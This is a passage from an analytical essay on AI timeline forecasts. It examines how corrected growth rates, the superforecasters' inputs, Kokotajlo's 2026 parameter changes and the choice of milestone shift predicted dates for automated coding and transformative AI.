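Recalculating the date for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor shows how the error affected it. The requirement is still 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and affordable compute still starts at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The growth rates and the limit on total algorithmic gains change in the table.

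| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in affordable compute | Limit on algorithmic gains | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra) | 1.9-fold (Cotra) | 1,000-fold (Cotra) | 2044 |
| 3-fold | 1.9-fold | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| 1.7-fold (the image recognition study) | 1.9-fold | None | 2039 |
| 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 1,000-fold | 2035 |
| 3-fold | 1.9-fold | None | 2032 |
| 3-fold | 3.6-fold | None | 2030 |

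Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the forecast date. With Cotra's numbers, algorithmic efficiency reaches its 1,000-fold limit in 2040. If it triples every year, it reaches the limit in 2026, but the project still can't afford the remaining compute until 2044. Raising the limit as well moves that date twelve years earlier.

Alexander judged that Cotra's trends for spending and hardware prices had been fairly accurate. But observed compute has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, well above the rate her trends imply after 2025. Correcting compute growth alone brings the date forward by nine years, so algorithms were the largest error in this example but not the only important one. Correcting both gives a date of 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. The exact match is partly luck, because that model has a higher compute requirement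 and includes feedback.

Cotra's range of uncertainty did not cover the error either. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. He cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had earlier criticised her for entering compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of ranges.

### Other people's numbers in Cotra's model

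The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed how other people's parameters would change the same model's results. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), answered forecasting questions about global catastrophes. Hadshar worked out what their answers implied for Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

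| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

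The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's dates later without changing the quantity or the compute requirement. Their median inputs gave a median date of about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. Their most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a date after 2100. In the simplified medium-horizon example, their numbers also move the date, from 2044 to about 2080.

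The superforecasters were closer than Cotra to the true rate of algorithmic progress. Their date was still later because they expected spending to grow so slowly, which had the largest effect of any input Hadshar compared. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024.

Some of the gap comes from how the tournament worded its questions. For example, it asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. Several superforecasters also used outdated prices. Hadshar's comparison therefore mixes real disagreement with mistakes and mismatched questions, but all of these affected the forecast through its parameters.

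### What moved Kokotajlo's date in April 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he changed two parameters. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

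A simplified calculation can separate the effect of changing the quantity from the effect of changing the parameters. Suppose the best model's 80% time horizon was 2.4 hours, a fifth of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon. A horizon of three working years (6,000 hours) is then 11.3 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 9.7. The table shows how much earlier the threshold arrives after each change.

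| Change | Every doubling takes equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months | 17 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| Required time horizon from three years to one | 9 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Both | 23 months earlier | 13 months earlier |

The separate effects add up to slightly more than their combined effect, because a lower threshold leaves fewer doublings to speed up. The actual shift of about a year and a half lies between the two columns. Changing the doubling time moves the date almost twice as far as changing the threshold on the first curve, and about three times as far on the second.

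The new doubling time may be shorter partly because the measurement changed. The group had switched to METR's larger set of tasks, and Costa's comparison suggests that one doubling on the old set corresponds to about 1.2 on the new. A doubling time of 5.5 months would then become 4.6 months even if AI progress stayed the same. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, the threshold should also rise with the switch, but Kokotajlo lowered his. Some of the revision could therefore come from converting the trend without converting the threshold. The change of task set can't explain the whole revision, because Costa's ratio is rough and newer models had also continued the fast trend.

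Forecasts can also move without anyone re-estimating a trend. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic moved towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in April. Its author then changed his own date from 2032 to 2031, mainly because events such as the dispute between Anthropic and the US government resembled the AI 2027 scenario. The comparison treats dates for a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder and AGI as roughly interchangeable, so some of the movement it describes may come from a change of milestone.

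### Where the milestone makes the difference

The dispute over the November forecasts shows that the choice of milestone can matter even when everyone uses the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic but thought this forecast was unlikely to come true.

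Tadepalli's main objection is that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. Getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that dominates every field may require data from outside AI research, which companies can only collect slowly. The AI Futures Model treats that step as a continuation of the same progress. People who expect late dates often doubt this assumption, and METR's report doesn't test it. Someone could accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect the broader milestone many years later.

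Mowshowitz lists several other events that people may mean when they give a date, including AI's first major effect on the physical world, the point of no return and a visible takeover by AI. A forecaster can't convert a date for one of these events into a date for another by changing the doubling time of a capability measure, because the delays between them depend on institutions and physical work.

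### The spreads side by side

The table lists the comparisons. Its last column divides the longer wait by the shorter one, with both measured from the date of the forecast, so that forecasts of events next year and forecasts of events in 2050 can be compared on the same scale.

| What differs | Comparison | Dates | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Lifland's two methods, April 2025 | August 2027 and December 2028 | 1.6 |
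| Quantity | Lifland's two methods, May 2025 | February 2029 and March 2030 | 1.3 |
| Quantity | Kokotajlo's three methods, August 2026 | Nearly the same | About 1 |
| Quantity and feedback | Six methods for a Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | February 2027 to mid-2028 | About 6 |
| Quantity and starting value | Pace relative to AI 2027, by time horizon and by uplift | December 2026 and 2035 | 6 |
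| Parameter | Benchmark method with Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's inputs | 2027 and 2032 | About 3 |
| Parameter | Medium-horizon anchor with observed and original growth rates | 2030 and 2044 | 2.4 |
| Parameter | Cotra's model with her inputs and the tournament's | 2050 and 2090 | 2.3 |
| Parameter | Bend of the time horizon curve | 2028 and 2049 | About 10 |
| Parameter | Kokotajlo's doubling time, April 2026 | 10 to 17 months apart | 1.4 |
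| Threshold | Kokotajlo's required time horizon, one year or three | 3 to 9 months apart | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Threshold | Jurkovic's and Lifland's required time horizons, 1.5 months and 10 years | 8 to 28 months apart | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Milestone | All tasks and all occupations, 2023 survey | 2047 and 2116 | 3.9 |

When the changes in forecasts are measured in years, the table is evidence against the claim that the choice of quantity drives the disagreement. Changing the parameters moved several forecasts by between five and forty years. Switching quantities usually moved a forecast by less than a year and a half, and the one much larger difference came mainly from a revised starting value.

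The ratios are less one-sided. A spread of 16 months is small for a forecast of 2050 but large when the earliest date is three months away, so the November methods disagree proportionally more than Cotra and the superforecasters did. Much of that disagreement comes from the full model's feedback and starting value. Without that model, the ratio falls to about 2.4, similar to the effect of correcting Cotra's growth rates.

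The parameter rows also include a range, 2028 to 2049, that Kwa got by varying the bend of the curve across its plausible values. No forecaster's best guess spans that range, whereas the quantity rows compare dates that forecasters considered reasonable. The fairest comparison is from April 2025, when forecasters gave their best guesses for both methods. In that comparison, changing the inputs moved the date by up to five years, while changing the method moved it by at most 16 months.

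The choice of quantity still matters indirectly, because it determines which parameters a forecaster has to guess. The bend of the time horizon curve greatly affects forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon but hardly affects those that extrapolate uplift. Switching to uplift also makes the threshold less important, but the forecast then relies on the present value of uplift, which is poorly measured. Two quantities can therefore give the same central date with very different uncertainty around it.

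### How independent the methods are

One person usually chose the inputs for all the methods in a comparison. Someone who expects automated coding in 2028 may find a short doubling time plausible for uplift and a low threshold plausible for revenue. The methods would then agree because the same expectation shaped their inputs, even though each uses different data.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo's three matching dates would be stronger evidence if a different person had supplied the numbers for each method.

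A reader of Alexander's essay made a similar objection about Cotra, suggesting that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander doubted this, because he thought only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time and most of her other inputs had proved roughly right. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had moved the date ten years earlier through several other changes, so she had room to adjust. Neither could prove the point, but if forecasters do tune their inputs this way, comparisons like those in the table understate how much the choices of quantity and parameters matter.

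Forecasters also adjust their models' results for missing factors. In December 2025, Kokotajlo added a year to his model's dates, and Lifland moved his date for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half. These adjustments are as large as most of the differences between methods, so the final forecasts can be closer together or further apart than the models' results.

### From capability to output

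Nearly all the comparisons of quantities concern AI's ability to do research or write code. The revenue forecasts come closest to economic output, but the August version uses revenue only to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. The table can't show how much the forecast date would change if the same forecasters extrapolated world output instead.

The tournament provides rare but limited evidence, because its superforecasters also gave their own probabilities. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by then and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Their probability of this growth was less than a ninth of the model's probability that enough compute would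 be affordable.

That difference is proportionally larger than almost any other in these comparisons, but it has several causes. Hadshar thought the superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's compute requirement. Being able to afford a training run also doesn't mean anyone has built the model. The fall from 13% to 3.75% is closer to the effect of moving from capability to output, although the survey's definition of AGI also allowed for AI that transforms the economy.

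The answers were not fully consistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, but a 3.75% chance of it by 2070. A single consistent set of beliefs could not include both numbers, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.
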